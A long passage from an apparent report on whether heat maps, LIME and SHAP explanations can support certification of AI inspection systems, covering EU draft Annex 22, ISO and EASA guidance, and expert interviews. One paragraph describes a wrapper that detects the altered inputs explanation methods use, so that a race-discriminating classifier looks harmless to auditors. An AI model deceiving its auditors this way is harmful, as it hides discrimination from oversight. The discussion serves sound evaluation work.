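The vision transformer's explanations looked by far the most faithful when pixels were removed by setting them to zero, but second worst when they were blurred instead. Jia and colleagues prefer zeros for wafers because a blurred patch can preserve part of a defect. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of network, explanation method and way of removing pixels. A developer who is free to choose how pixels are removed can therefore choose the way that gives the better score.

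Another method, RISE, hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's confidence. On the wafers, its deletion scores were between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks, so the images contained decisive pixels that Grad-CAM had missed. On photographs of ordinary products, though, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks. The vision transformer's maps overlapped most with the true defects in those photographs but had the worst deletion score of the networks' own methods, so a map can look right to an inspector and still be a poor guide to what the network relies on.

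Researchers also tend to report favourable examples. *Explainable Temporal Attention-based Defect Detection For Fillet Joints* (2026) measures how far a welding network's confidence drops when only the highlighted pixels remain, but the heat maps it analyses for each defect come only from frames where confidence did not drop. Choosing frames this way may be sensible for finding typical pictures of each defect, but it doesn't measure how often the maps are wrong. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) finds that the problem is general, as most analyses of heat maps go image by image and include no statistical test over the whole dataset.

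### Searching for a cue nobody suspects

An examiner who reviews a network for hidden faults doesn't usually know which wrong cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, simulated this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They classed a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as sound if every cue moved less than 10 per cent.

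The hand X-ray test compared each heat map with an ideal map that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for networks that did not. A reviewer would have seen a bright tag in both cases. None of the feature attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

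The researchers also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible wrong cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
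| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps made people less willing to recommend a faulty network, but their ratings fell only to the middle of the scale. The only group that rejected the network had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how sensitive the network is to a feature the user defines, so someone has to think of the right feature first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

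A heat map can highlight only what is in the image. In an experiment described in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a red patch and mistook a sheep without one for a cow. Grad-CAM could not reveal this reliance because the picture contained no patch. The researchers found it by tracing which training images, and which parts of them, had influenced the decision. Similarly, if a model relied on a cue that appears only on weld scans from one factory, an examiner would not discover this from heat maps of scans without the cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that attribution methods can miss other kinds of fault, such as sensitivity to geometric changes in the image.

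### Conflicting and deceptive explanations

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. They also compared methods on several kinds of data, including photographs. LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of a photograph in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad gave almost uncorrelated rankings of individual pixels (0.001).

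Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A developer could generate several heat maps for each weld scan and submit the one that best covers the crack. To prevent this, an examiner has to specify the method and its settings before seeing any results.

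A dishonest developer could go further and build a model whose faults LIME and SHAP don't reveal. Both methods test a network on altered copies of an input, which often look different from real data. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided purely on a sensitive attribute such as race, and wrapped each in a program that recognised altered copies and passed them to a harmless model. The wrapped classifiers still discriminated on real cases. In the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked a harmless feature first in 91 to 100 per cent of test cases, depending on the dataset, and SHAP was wrong nearly as often. With two harmless features SHAP did better, because it spread the scores over several features.

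The attack worked only if the wrapper could distinguish altered copies from real data fairly accurately, and a wrapper built to defeat LIME did not work against SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A certification body can more simply run its own real scans through the system and count the misses, because the wrapped network has to behave on real scans as it will in service.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

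Explanations sometimes reveal faults that a good test score hides. Besides the inspection example, Kauffmann and colleagues studied a system that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with an accuracy of 88.6 per cent. Its explanations showed that the underlying model treated two X-rays as similar because both contained text-like annotations. On images from one of the two sources, the system wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients who did not have it. An examiner could have discovered this by calculating accuracy separately for each source, but that requires a record of where each image came from, which the explanation did not need.

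Reviewing heat maps one at a time is an inefficient way to find such faults. Spectral relevance analysis groups the heat maps of many images, so that an unusual strategy appears as a separate cluster. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), the method has uncovered watermarks and other artefacts, but a person still has to decide whether each cluster represents a fault. Clark and colleagues' result applies here too, because watermarked pictures might form a cluster even if the network ignores the watermark.

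Two recent studies measured how often an automatic method detects shortcuts that researchers planted. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), which covers data recorded over time rather than images, reports that its method identified 79 per cent of the datasets with a shortcut and raised no false alarms.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that use an image and a text together. Its method measures how much the image and the text each contribute to a prediction, then compares this with what is normal for that classifier. At one setting it flagged every case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A more sensitive setting raised detection of text shortcuts to 81.0 per cent, but produced false alarm rates of 4.4 per cent on one dataset and 6.7 per cent on the other.

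### How much a passed or failed review should change an examiner's mind

With rates like these, an examiner can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a review of explanations should change the judgement about a network. The following inputs are illustrative. Suppose 10 per cent of the networks that developers submit rely on a wrong cue, and the review passes 95 per cent of the sound networks and 80 per cent of the faulty ones. Then

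P(sound | pass) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.855 / 0.935 ≈ 0.91,

P(faulty | fail) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.020 / 0.065 ≈ 0.31.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 networks are faulty. The test would pass 935 networks, including 80 of the faulty ones, so a pass raises the probability that a network is sound only from 90 to about 91 per cent. It would fail the other 65, of which 20 are faulty, so a fail raises the probability of a fault from 10 to about 31 per cent.

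The difference arises because most faulty networks pass. A pass is only 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 times as likely for a sound network as for a faulty one, whereas a fail is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 times as likely for a faulty network as for a sound one. If the review caught more faults, a pass would be worth more. The table keeps the assumption that 10 per cent of networks are faulty and adds the measured rates from the two studies, with the higher of the two false alarm rates for *Which Modality Decides?*:

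| Source of the rates | Sound networks that pass | Faulty networks that pass | Belief in soundness after a pass | Suspicion of a fault after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 95% | 80% | 91% | 31% |
| *Which Modality Decides?* | 93.3% | 19.0% | 98% | 57% |
| *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* | 100% | 21% | 98% | 100% |

At the measured rates, about 2 per cent of the networks that pass would be faulty, compared with 10 per cent before testing, a substantial reduction. But these results are close to the best an examiner could hope for, because the researchers planted simple shortcuts of the kind their methods are designed to detect, and *Which Modality Decides?* counts individual inputs rather than whole networks. Treating a network that fails as certainly faulty also assumes that the time-series method never raises a false alarm, which no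 finite test can establish. If the time-series method could not detect half of all wrong cues, about 60 per cent of faulty networks would pass, and the chance that a passing network is sound would be only about 94 per cent, up from 90 per cent before testing.

A second explanation method may not help much. Under the illustrative rates, passing two independent checks would raise the belief that the model is sound to about 93 per cent. But LIME and SHAP are far from independent, since both blank out regions of the image, and they rank those regions almost identically on the photographs that Krishna and colleagues used. If one misses a fault, the other probably will too.

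A direct test of performance can provide much stronger evidence than a heat map. Suppose the examiner suspects that the network relies on the band of scanner noise, and collects 29 scans of cracks without it. A network that relied on the noise might find 90 per cent of these cracks, and a sound network 99.9 per cent. If the network finds all 29, the examiner's confidence that it does not depend on the noise rises from 90 to more than 99 per cent. No number of clean heat maps could raise confidence as much, because each new map tends to repeat the blind spots of the earlier ones. However, the test rules out only the suspected cue, and the examiner might never have suspected the noise without an explanation that highlighted it.

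A failed review calls for the same kind of test. A network with a 31 per cent chance of being faulty is still more likely to be sound, so the examiner has reason to demand more evidence but not yet to refuse a certificate. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, comparing the networks on different pictures showed which ones relied on the watermark, which the heat maps could not do. When the watermark no longer indicated which animal was in the picture, the AUROC of the networks that relied on it fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while that of the networks trained with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal stayed at 0.89.

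## Rules that make explanations part of acceptance

The European Union's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing require someone to review which features a network based its decisions on before a factory approves the network's test results. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act includes this step. The draft, *Annex 22*, would be added to the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which drug factories have to follow. According to the European Commission, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it in cooperation with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

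The draft covers frozen models that always give the same output for the same input, in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A frozen network that rejects defective vials is one example. Under the draft, factories should not use generative AI or models that keep learning for these applications.

### A camera that rejects defective vials

EU rules require factories to inspect every filled container of an injectable medicine. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) lists typical defects, including particles, cracks, wrong fill levels and missing stoppers. In conventional camera systems, engineers write a "vision recipe" that defines which image features indicate which defect. An examiner can read the recipe and object to a feature before any test. A neural network finds its own features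 in training, so nobody can review them until training is finished.

Under Section 8.1 of the draft, the system should record the features that contributed to a particular decision during testing, such as a rejection. Where applicable, the factory should use SHAP, LIME, heat maps or similar techniques to highlight those features. Another section calls for a confidence score for each decision. For a vial with a cracked neck, the record might consist of the photograph, the correct label, the decision to reject, a confidence of 0.97 and a heat map that is brightest at the neck. These duties apply only to testing, so the factory would not have to explain why the camera rejected a vial in routine production.

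A heat map alone may not satisfy section 8.1 of the draft, which defines a feature as "a pattern in data that can be reduced to a simpler higher-level representation". A crack line fits that definition, but a heat map shows only bright pixels, and somebody has to decide what pattern they represent. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) called the definition abstract and ambiguous in its response to the consultation, and proposed defining a feature as a single measurable characteristic of the model's input data. For an image network, that could mean the brightness of a single pixel. A factory could then comply with section 8.1 by storing heat maps, without anyone having to say whether they show a crack, a reflection or a scratch.

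The draft uses a rejection as its example, but the dangerous error is accepting a defective vial. If the network misses a crack, its heat map may show nothing unusual at the neck. A reviewer who looked only at explanations of rejections would miss the vials that could harm a patient.

Under Section 8.2, approving test results includes reviewing the recorded features. The review should ensure that the model bases its decisions on "relevant and appropriate features", and its extent depends on the risk. The draft does not specify a reviewer, although it makes an expert on the manufacturing process responsible for describing the intended use and setting the performance criteria. A factory would probably have the same expert do the review with a data scientist and the quality department. If the camera's supplier trained and tested the network, the factory still has to do its own review of the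 documentation.

The manufacturer therefore gives the approval in section 8.2. A medicines inspector may see the record only later, during an inspection, and can ask why the factory accepted a network that appeared to rely on an irrelevant feature. In an interview with Bioprocess Online (2026), EMA's Brendan Cuddy said that manufacturers seem to need to explain their control strategy in clear terms during an inspection. Factory staff could do this without knowing why the network rejected a particular vial.

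The rules on independent test data complicate the review. Anyone who reads the heat maps has seen the test images, and under the draft, such people should not help to train the same model. In an organisation too small to separate the roles, they may help, but only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. A data scientist who discovers in the review that the network relies on reflections is therefore the wrong person to correct it. The factory would also have good reason to collect new test vials, since the old ones would no longer be independent.

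### What would justify refusing the camera

Suppose the factory makes 200 cracked vials in a laboratory and photographs them in a new plastic carrier, while the intact vials come from the production line in worn carriers. The network rejects all 200 cracked vials, but in 180 of the heat maps the brightest area is the edge of the carrier.

The reviewer has reason to withhold approval, since the edge of a carrier is plainly irrelevant. But the network may not be faulty, because heat maps can highlight a conspicuous mark that a network ignores. The factory can check by photographing the cracked vials in worn carriers. If the network rejects only 120 of the 200, it has failed an ordinary performance test, and the explanation helped by showing which test to run. If it still rejects all 200, the reviewer can approve it despite the heat maps.

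A suspicious feature is harder to assess when the factory cannot vary it. For example, cracks might occur only in slightly tinted vials from one supplier, and the heat maps might cover the whole vial. Nobody could then tell whether the network detects cracks or tinted glass. Under section 8.2, the reviewer could refuse approval for that reason, even if the network met every performance target. The reviewer could also approve the network and note that all known cracks occur in tinted glass. The draft gives no basis for choosing between these options.

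Reviewers can miss a fault if they judge one case at a time. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Bhandari, 2026) describes a model that graded the risk of manufacturing incidents from written reports. It had learned from a sterile factory and looked for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, whose reports lacked those words, it graded every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high. Quality staff approved each result because each looked reasonable. Bhandari, a compliance consultant, and the client found the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site.

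Highlighting the influential words in each report might not have helped, because the cause was a missing word. Someone reviewing a camera system should therefore compare features and errors across groups of vials. The draft suggests dividing the test data by site, equipment, product and type of defect, but it does not say that the feature review should use these groups.

### The missing pass mark

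The draft is much more specific about performance than about features:

| Question | Performance | Features |
|---|---|---|
| What does the factory record? | Suitable metrics, such as sensitivity and specificity | The features that contributed to decisions |
| Who sets the standard? | An expert on the process | Nobody named |
| When? | Before acceptance testing | No standard to set |
| What is the minimum? | The performance of the process that the model replaces | None |
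| How much data? | Enough for adequate statistical confidence, in each subgroup | Not specified |
| What follows a poor result? | The factory documents, investigates and fully justifies it | Not specified |

Suppose human inspectors at the factory find 85 per cent of vials with hairline cracks and 99 per cent of vials with missing stoppers. The camera has to do at least as well. To show this with 95 per cent confidence and no misses, it must find 19 out of 19 hairline cracks (0.85¹⁹ is about 0.046) and 299 out of 299 missing stoppers. A regulatory inspector can check both figures. For the features, the draft doesn't specify how many heat maps to review or what share may highlight something irrelevant.

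Factories may struggle to meet even the minimum performance requirement. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace. Makers of injectable medicines should be better prepared, because an existing annex already requires automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection.

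A failed performance test does not automatically rule out the camera either. Under the draft, a failure to meet the acceptance criteria should be "documented, investigated, and fully justified", so a factory might still be able to justify using the network. The factory would have to defend accepting a detection rate below its own written target, but it has no such target for judging a strange heat map.

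Manufacturers could close this gap themselves by adding a criterion to the test plan for the features the network relies on. The plan might require the factory to digitally replace the carrier in 299 images of rejected vials, and the network to reject every one of them again. Passing would show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of such rejections do not depend on the carrier. If the network accepted any of the edited images, it would fail the acceptance criteria. This test measures the network's behaviour directly, so the factory would not have to decide how bright a heat map may be outside the vial.

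### What the consultation changed

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) reported in February that it had received about 1,300 comments, was revising the draft and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year.

Many of the responses opposed the ban on generative and adaptive models in critical applications. For example, LifeFactFuture's *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22* rejects blanket bans and asks for case-by-case evaluation. ISPE also objected to the ban and commented on many individual lines, but proposed no change to section 8.1 or 8.2. It does, however, want the annex to state what regulators expect and leave out how manufacturers should achieve it. Such a revision might delete SHAP, LIME and heat maps from section 8.1 but keep the review in section 8.2.

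The most direct challenge comes from IFPMA, the pharmaceutical industry's international federation. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) distinguishes explainability (why a system made a decision) from interpretability (what its output means in context). It argues that the demand for explainability arose from systems that use personal data to make decisions, whereas factories already base quality decisions on complex control systems, so interpretability "might be sufficient". For the vial camera, a message such as "crack, neck" would then be enough, without an explanation of what led the network to that result.

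The purpose of section 8.2 is to discover whether the network relies on irrelevant features. A network that recognises the carrier could display "crack, neck" just as confidently as one that recognises cracks. The federation is right that a vial is not owed an explanation, but the section doesn't assume that it is.

Drapeau's technical objection to section 8 is that a large language model asked to explain an answer produces more text, which may be plausible without describing the computation behind the answer. Drapeau considers feature attribution useful for more tractable models. The draft excludes language models from critical applications, so the objection would matter mainly if the final text allowed them.

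EMA held a workshop on that possibility on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open to experts, and on the second the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics:

- regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models;
- technical reliability and incident response;
- human oversight and accountability;
- validation and lifecycle management;
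- strategic risk and the limits of compliance;
- cybersecurity and outsourced activities.

EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the notice for the event, includes transparency among the principles to discuss. But its question about what evidence would justify relying on guardrails around generative AI gives validation data, stress tests and failure analyses as examples, none of which is explainability. The inspectors' group may well keep section 8 for ordinary classifiers, since its questions to the experts were about other kinds of model.

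EMA expected the workshop to produce a report. According to Bhandari, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a news item on the inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the annex's target date. Drapeau says that is the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, in which case publication could come later. Until the annex is published, inspectors cannot fail a factory for breaching section 8.

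### Road vehicles: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 deals with accidents in which a road vehicle's equipment works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera overlooks a pedestrian with an umbrella. Likewise, nothing is broken when the robot camera misses a crouching worker. Under the standard, manufacturers look for both known and unknown hazardous situations, and development ends with an evaluation and a recommendation on whether to release the function.

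ISO 21448 reportedly allows a manufacturer to use an analysis of a network's interpretability as a pass/fail criterion, but doing so would be optional. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) places the standard's guidance on machine learning in Annex D, which ISO (2022) labels "informative", meaning that it offers advice and sets no requirements. A manufacturer that follows the standard could adopt an interpretability criterion and hold back a vehicle that fails it, while a competitor relies on driving tests and never analyses interpretability. BSI's *BS ISO 21448:2022* (2022) lists the standard as current but under review, so the guidance may change.

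ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, complements ISO 21448 and gives explanations a more definite role. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi (2026) looked for demands for explanations in four publications on vehicle safety, including these two, graded each demand as hard or soft, and recorded any gaps. According to Priyadershi, ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property. It also includes a model of cause and effect, which it ties to the mandatory safety analysis, and lists counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks among the techniques.

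For the pedestrian with the umbrella, the chain of causes might be that the umbrella hides the head and shoulders, the network's score falls below its threshold, the brakes do not engage and the car hits the pedestrian. In a counterfactual analysis, engineers would remove only the umbrella from the image. If the network then detects the pedestrian, the umbrella contributed to the miss, and the engineers can collect more images of people with umbrellas or add a second sensor.

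An explanation could also become a condition that the network must meet. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 start with an assurance argument and derive the AI system's safety requirements from sources that include the functional requirements, the range of possible inputs, the safety analyses and a list of AI safety properties. If they choose explainability as one of these properties, they can turn it into a requirement and test for it. For instance, they might require that engineers be able to identify the cause of at least 95 per cent of missed pedestrians in a test set. A network that fell short would fail its safety requirements, whatever its detection rate.

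How strict such a requirement is depends on the developer. Priyadershi acknowledges that these standards describe outcomes but don't prescribe methods, so turning their requirements into testable criteria for explanations takes interpretation. Two assessors could disagree about whether a heat map satisfies the same clause. The specification resembles TR 5469 in that developers choose the properties their system needs.

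### Aviation: explanations for engineers and for pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two purposes of explanation. Some explanations support learning assurance, the evidence that engineers built and tested a network properly, and are meant for developers and the authority that examines their work. Others support human-machine interaction by helping the person using the system.

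*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines both purposes, using a camera system that detects other aircraft. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops such systems, produced the report in a joint project. It also distinguishes methods that explain a system as a whole from methods that explain a single output.

If the network misses aircraft against bright clouds, engineers could find this pattern by analyzing the whole test set, and an examiner could then demand more flights in those conditions or forbid the system's use in them. This analysis would fit into Cima and colleagues' development process, in which engineers who evaluate the trained network on test data also study its failures and pass the findings to the safety assessment.

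A pilot has only seconds to react when the system detects an aircraft on a collision course, so a box around the aircraft with its distance is more useful to the pilot than a map of influential pixels. The way to evaluate this kind of explanation is to test in a simulator whether pilots react faster and more accurately with it. But even a display that works well for pilots gives an examiner no assurance about the aircraft the network misses, because it shows no box around them.

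When the project began, EASA treated it as an open question whether explanations would help with learning assurance. One aim was to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill, "if any". A technique that fills a gap adds to the evidence an applicant must supply rather than replacing a test.

Cima and colleagues' report sets no requirement that an applicant could fail, since its disclaimer rules out any binding advice or expectations about future certification. EASA's April 2021 guidance for systems that assist humans set out objectives to prepare applicants for later requirements. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, but a proposal does not set conditions for approval either.

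### Where an explanation can change the outcome

Annex 22 is the only one of these texts that would build a review of explanations into every approval it covers, so it comes closest to letting a system fail on explanations alone:

| Text | Can an explanation block approval? | Can it reduce other evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Yes, once in force, if the reviewer finds the features irrelevant | No |
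| ISO 21448 | Only if the manufacturer adopts a criterion for it | Only through the manufacturer's own argument |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, if the developer makes explainability a safety requirement | Only through the developer's own assurance argument |
| EASA and Daedalean report | No, because it is not binding | No |

Annex 22 allows a factory to test less only when a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The factory must then monitor that person's training and performance, and may need a person to check every output. This helps little with the vial camera, because rechecking only the rejected vials would not catch defective vials the camera had accepted, and the camera would save little work if inspectors rechecked every vial.

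The draft offers no such reduction in testing for better explanations. A factory with convincing heat maps for every rejected vial needs just as many cracked vials for its performance test as one whose heat maps are barely acceptable. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to produce explanations that raise no questions, but little reason to look for ones that might expose a fault.

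## What certifiers and safety engineers say explanations are worth

Published rules rarely state how far an examiner should believe an explanation, so much depends on the examiner's judgement. Fresz and colleagues held 15 interviews between January and March 2024 with experts in certification and explainable AI from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They concluded that explanations help developers build safer systems but will probably have a limited effect on certification.

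### Fifteen interviews

Fresz and colleagues summarise how much influence on certification each person expected explanations to have. They also rate each person's expertise, which makes it possible to separate the five who actively research explanation methods from the rest:

| Expected influence | All 15 | Researchers of explanation methods | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 | 0 | 3 |
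| Medium | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium to high | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All five researchers expected at least a medium influence, compared with four of the other ten interviewees. The researchers may know better what the methods can do, or they may overrate their own subject. With so few people, the difference could also be chance. The interview guide has no question asking for such a rating, so Fresz and colleagues presumably derived the ratings from the conversations.

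They found the interviewees through their own professional networks, choosing people whose projects or publications showed knowledge of certification or explainable AI. They discarded two further interviews because the interviewees knew too little about either. *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German white paper by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues on the same interviews, says that the interviewees worked for industrial companies, testing and certification bodies, and applied research institutes, but doesn't say how many worked for each.

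The table therefore can't show what share of certifiers holds each opinion. Fresz and colleagues argue that interviewing more people with similar knowledge would have added nothing, because the main opinions converged. That may be true, but people from the same networks have probably read the same papers and worked on similar projects.

The interviews also recorded expectations rather than decisions. On certification, the interviewers asked whether explanations should play a role, not whether one had ever changed the outcome of an assessment. The successes in the published summary include errors that explanations revealed in an image application and a bias they revealed in a text application, but no certificate granted or refused because of an explanation.

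### Performance thresholds or a search for faults

Some interviewees expected little from explanations because they thought performance thresholds and other rules were already enough, or that no explanation of a complex system could be reliable and complete enough. One considered explanations relevant only if somebody could guarantee them. Another wanted developers to use models simple enough to read directly. A third had more hope for performance metrics and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property, such as giving the same answer when an image becomes slightly brighter.

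Almost all the interviewees agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. The white paper warns that such studies may measure how useful an explanation feels rather than how useful it is, and that people may like a misleading explanation. Two interviewees doubted that technical standards bodies should settle the matter, because they saw explainability as more of a social question.

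Most of the other camp had used explanations successfully. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects belongs in it even if it produces no score. They wanted explanations to be one small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal verification, with human inspectors still making the judgement. TÜV AUSTRIA takes a similar position. Developers use explanations to look for faults, but the statistical test remains the core of the assessment.

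The two camps disagree more about where explanations should be used than about what they can do. Suppose heat maps lead a developer to discover that a weld-inspection network relies on scanner noise. The developer collects better scans and retrains the network, and the certifier then tests the new version. The heat maps have made the system safer, but the certifier can measure the improvement without seeing them.

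The second camp could still ask for a record of the search for faults. If the search found none, the value of that record depends on how likely the search was to find them. For ultrasonic recordings, it may have been unlikely to. One interviewee had tested explanation methods that could not detect features in the frequencies of a signal. Another had obtained useful explanations for images but not for data recorded over time.

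One interviewee suggested that certifiers might have to approve an AI system if they expect it to reduce injuries overall, because nobody can set and verify exact safety thresholds for AI as engineers do for other equipment. An explanation would then matter only if it changed the estimate of how many people the system would protect or harm.

### Evidence that nobody checks for correctness

Two interviewees with the highest rating for certification expertise said that certifiers have no established procedure for checking whether a manufacturer's evidence is correct. Certifiers check whether the evidence meets the requirements of a standard and assume that it is correct. One of the two interviewees still expected explanations to have a medium influence, while the other expected a low one.

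For conventional equipment, this assumption is usually reasonable. If a manufacturer has to show that a relay survives a million switching operations, the certifier checks that the test followed the standard and that the record is complete. If the record is false, somebody has lied or made a mistake, and another laboratory can find out by repeating the test.

An accurately recorded explanation can still be wrong, because software can calculate a heat map exactly as designed and misrepresent the network. The white paper notes that nobody can guarantee that explanations from LIME and SHAP are correct, so manufacturers may produce false evidence unintentionally. The experiments with disguised classifiers showed that they can also do so deliberately, but a dishonest manufacturer can falsify a relay test too.

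A heat map could mislead an honest developer, as this invented example shows. The scanner used on the cracked test pieces leaves a short silent gap at the edge of each recording, and the network learns to treat the gap as a sign of a crack. The developer then runs SHAP with a setting that hides a region by zeroing its signal. The signal in the gap is already zero, so hiding it changes nothing, and SHAP gives the gap a score of zero. The heat map highlights only other regions, perhaps including the echo from the crack.

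A certifier who repeated the calculation with the same settings would get nearly the same map. To find the fault, someone would have to fill the gap with ordinary background noise and check whether the network stopped reporting the crack. Dandl, Ewald and Valer (2025) warn more generally that overlooked technical details can lead to misleading interpretations of explanations in AI governance.

Many developers would probably not notice such a mistake. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight had assumed their explanations were faithful to the model or had not checked, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Ease of use or good documentation influenced 18 people's choice of method, while rigorous research influenced only ten.

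Even so, 26 of the 34 said explanations had been at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part. Only three respondents gave regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey is only indirect evidence about certification. It suggests that a developer can sincerely recommend an explanation to an examiner without having tested it.

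Someone has to take responsibility for the correctness of explanations. Fresz and colleagues doubt that manufacturers can guarantee it with present methods. Alternatively, certifiers could examine how a manufacturer produced each explanation, but they would need detailed knowledge of the methods. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had already reported that a precise and correct explanation could give an authority confidence, but that concrete methods for showing an explanation is correct were still lacking.

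In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber expect certification to rely mainly on analysing how developers create their systems. An examiner could correctly confirm that the weld network's developer ran SHAP at the right stage, recorded the settings and filed the maps, even though the network still relied on the silent gap.

A checklist of accepted methods would not help either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes an item on whether developers use recognised methods to produce understandable explanations. A SHAP heatmap that highlights a crack could meet this item, because SHAP is a recognised method and the highlighted patch is easy to understand, but the heatmap would not by itself show that the inspection system is safe.

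### Agreement between methods and agreement with physics

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) suggests that examiners test explanations by comparing several explanation methods. The methods should give the same explanation for the same model or decision, and generally give different explanations for different ones. The comparison is fair only if the methods serve the same purpose, so an examiner shouldn't compare a LIME explanation of one decision with a SHAP summary of the whole model.

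The second condition serves the same purpose as the sanity checks for heat maps. As the proposal states, agreement between methods is persuasive only if they tend to make different errors, and LIME and SHAP would both miss the silent gap if they hid regions in the same way.

*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes comparing explanations with physical laws and other established knowledge, as part of an audit trail that regulators could examine. It likens explanation to structural inspection, because both can show why something works as well as how it has performed so far. But a heat map only describes the network, so reading one is less direct than inspecting a structure. A map that misrepresents the network would still pass the proposed comparison if it highlighted the crack, as it would pass the similar test in the Fraunhofer catalogue.

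Regulators have shown interest in the same kind of check. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK medicines regulator convened a group of regulators, clinicians and data scientists. The group examined three models that predicted heart attacks from the synthetic records of 10,000 people. The models relied on somewhat different features. For example, age came first in one ranking but was not among the top five in another.

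The regulators concluded that assessors should compare several models before choosing one and check whether the models' influential features agree with clinical knowledge. In this example, the explanations would not have been needed to choose a model, because a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did better than the other two models on all four performance measures. Explanations could have changed the choice only if they had revealed a serious fault in the random forest, or if a simpler model had performed about as well, in which case the regulators would have preferred the simpler one.

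The group also saw a medically sensible explanation accompany a wrong prediction. A neural network classified a patient as high-risk with 97 per cent confidence, but the patient was recorded as low-risk. The data scientists ran LIME 20 times to check that its explanation was stable. LIME attributed the prediction to the patient's age, weight and history of stroke, kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, all of which Alattal and colleagues describe as clinically valid reasons. A reviewer who checked only whether the reasons made sense would have accepted the prediction.

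### Where explanations fit in a safety case

A safety case is an assurance argument about safety in which the developer has to state what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove. UK nuclear regulation makes safety cases mandatory, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). Safety cases partly answer the two interviewees' objection. If a developer submits a heat map to show that a network responds to cracks, the developer must also claim that the map is faithful, and an examiner can ask for evidence of that claim.

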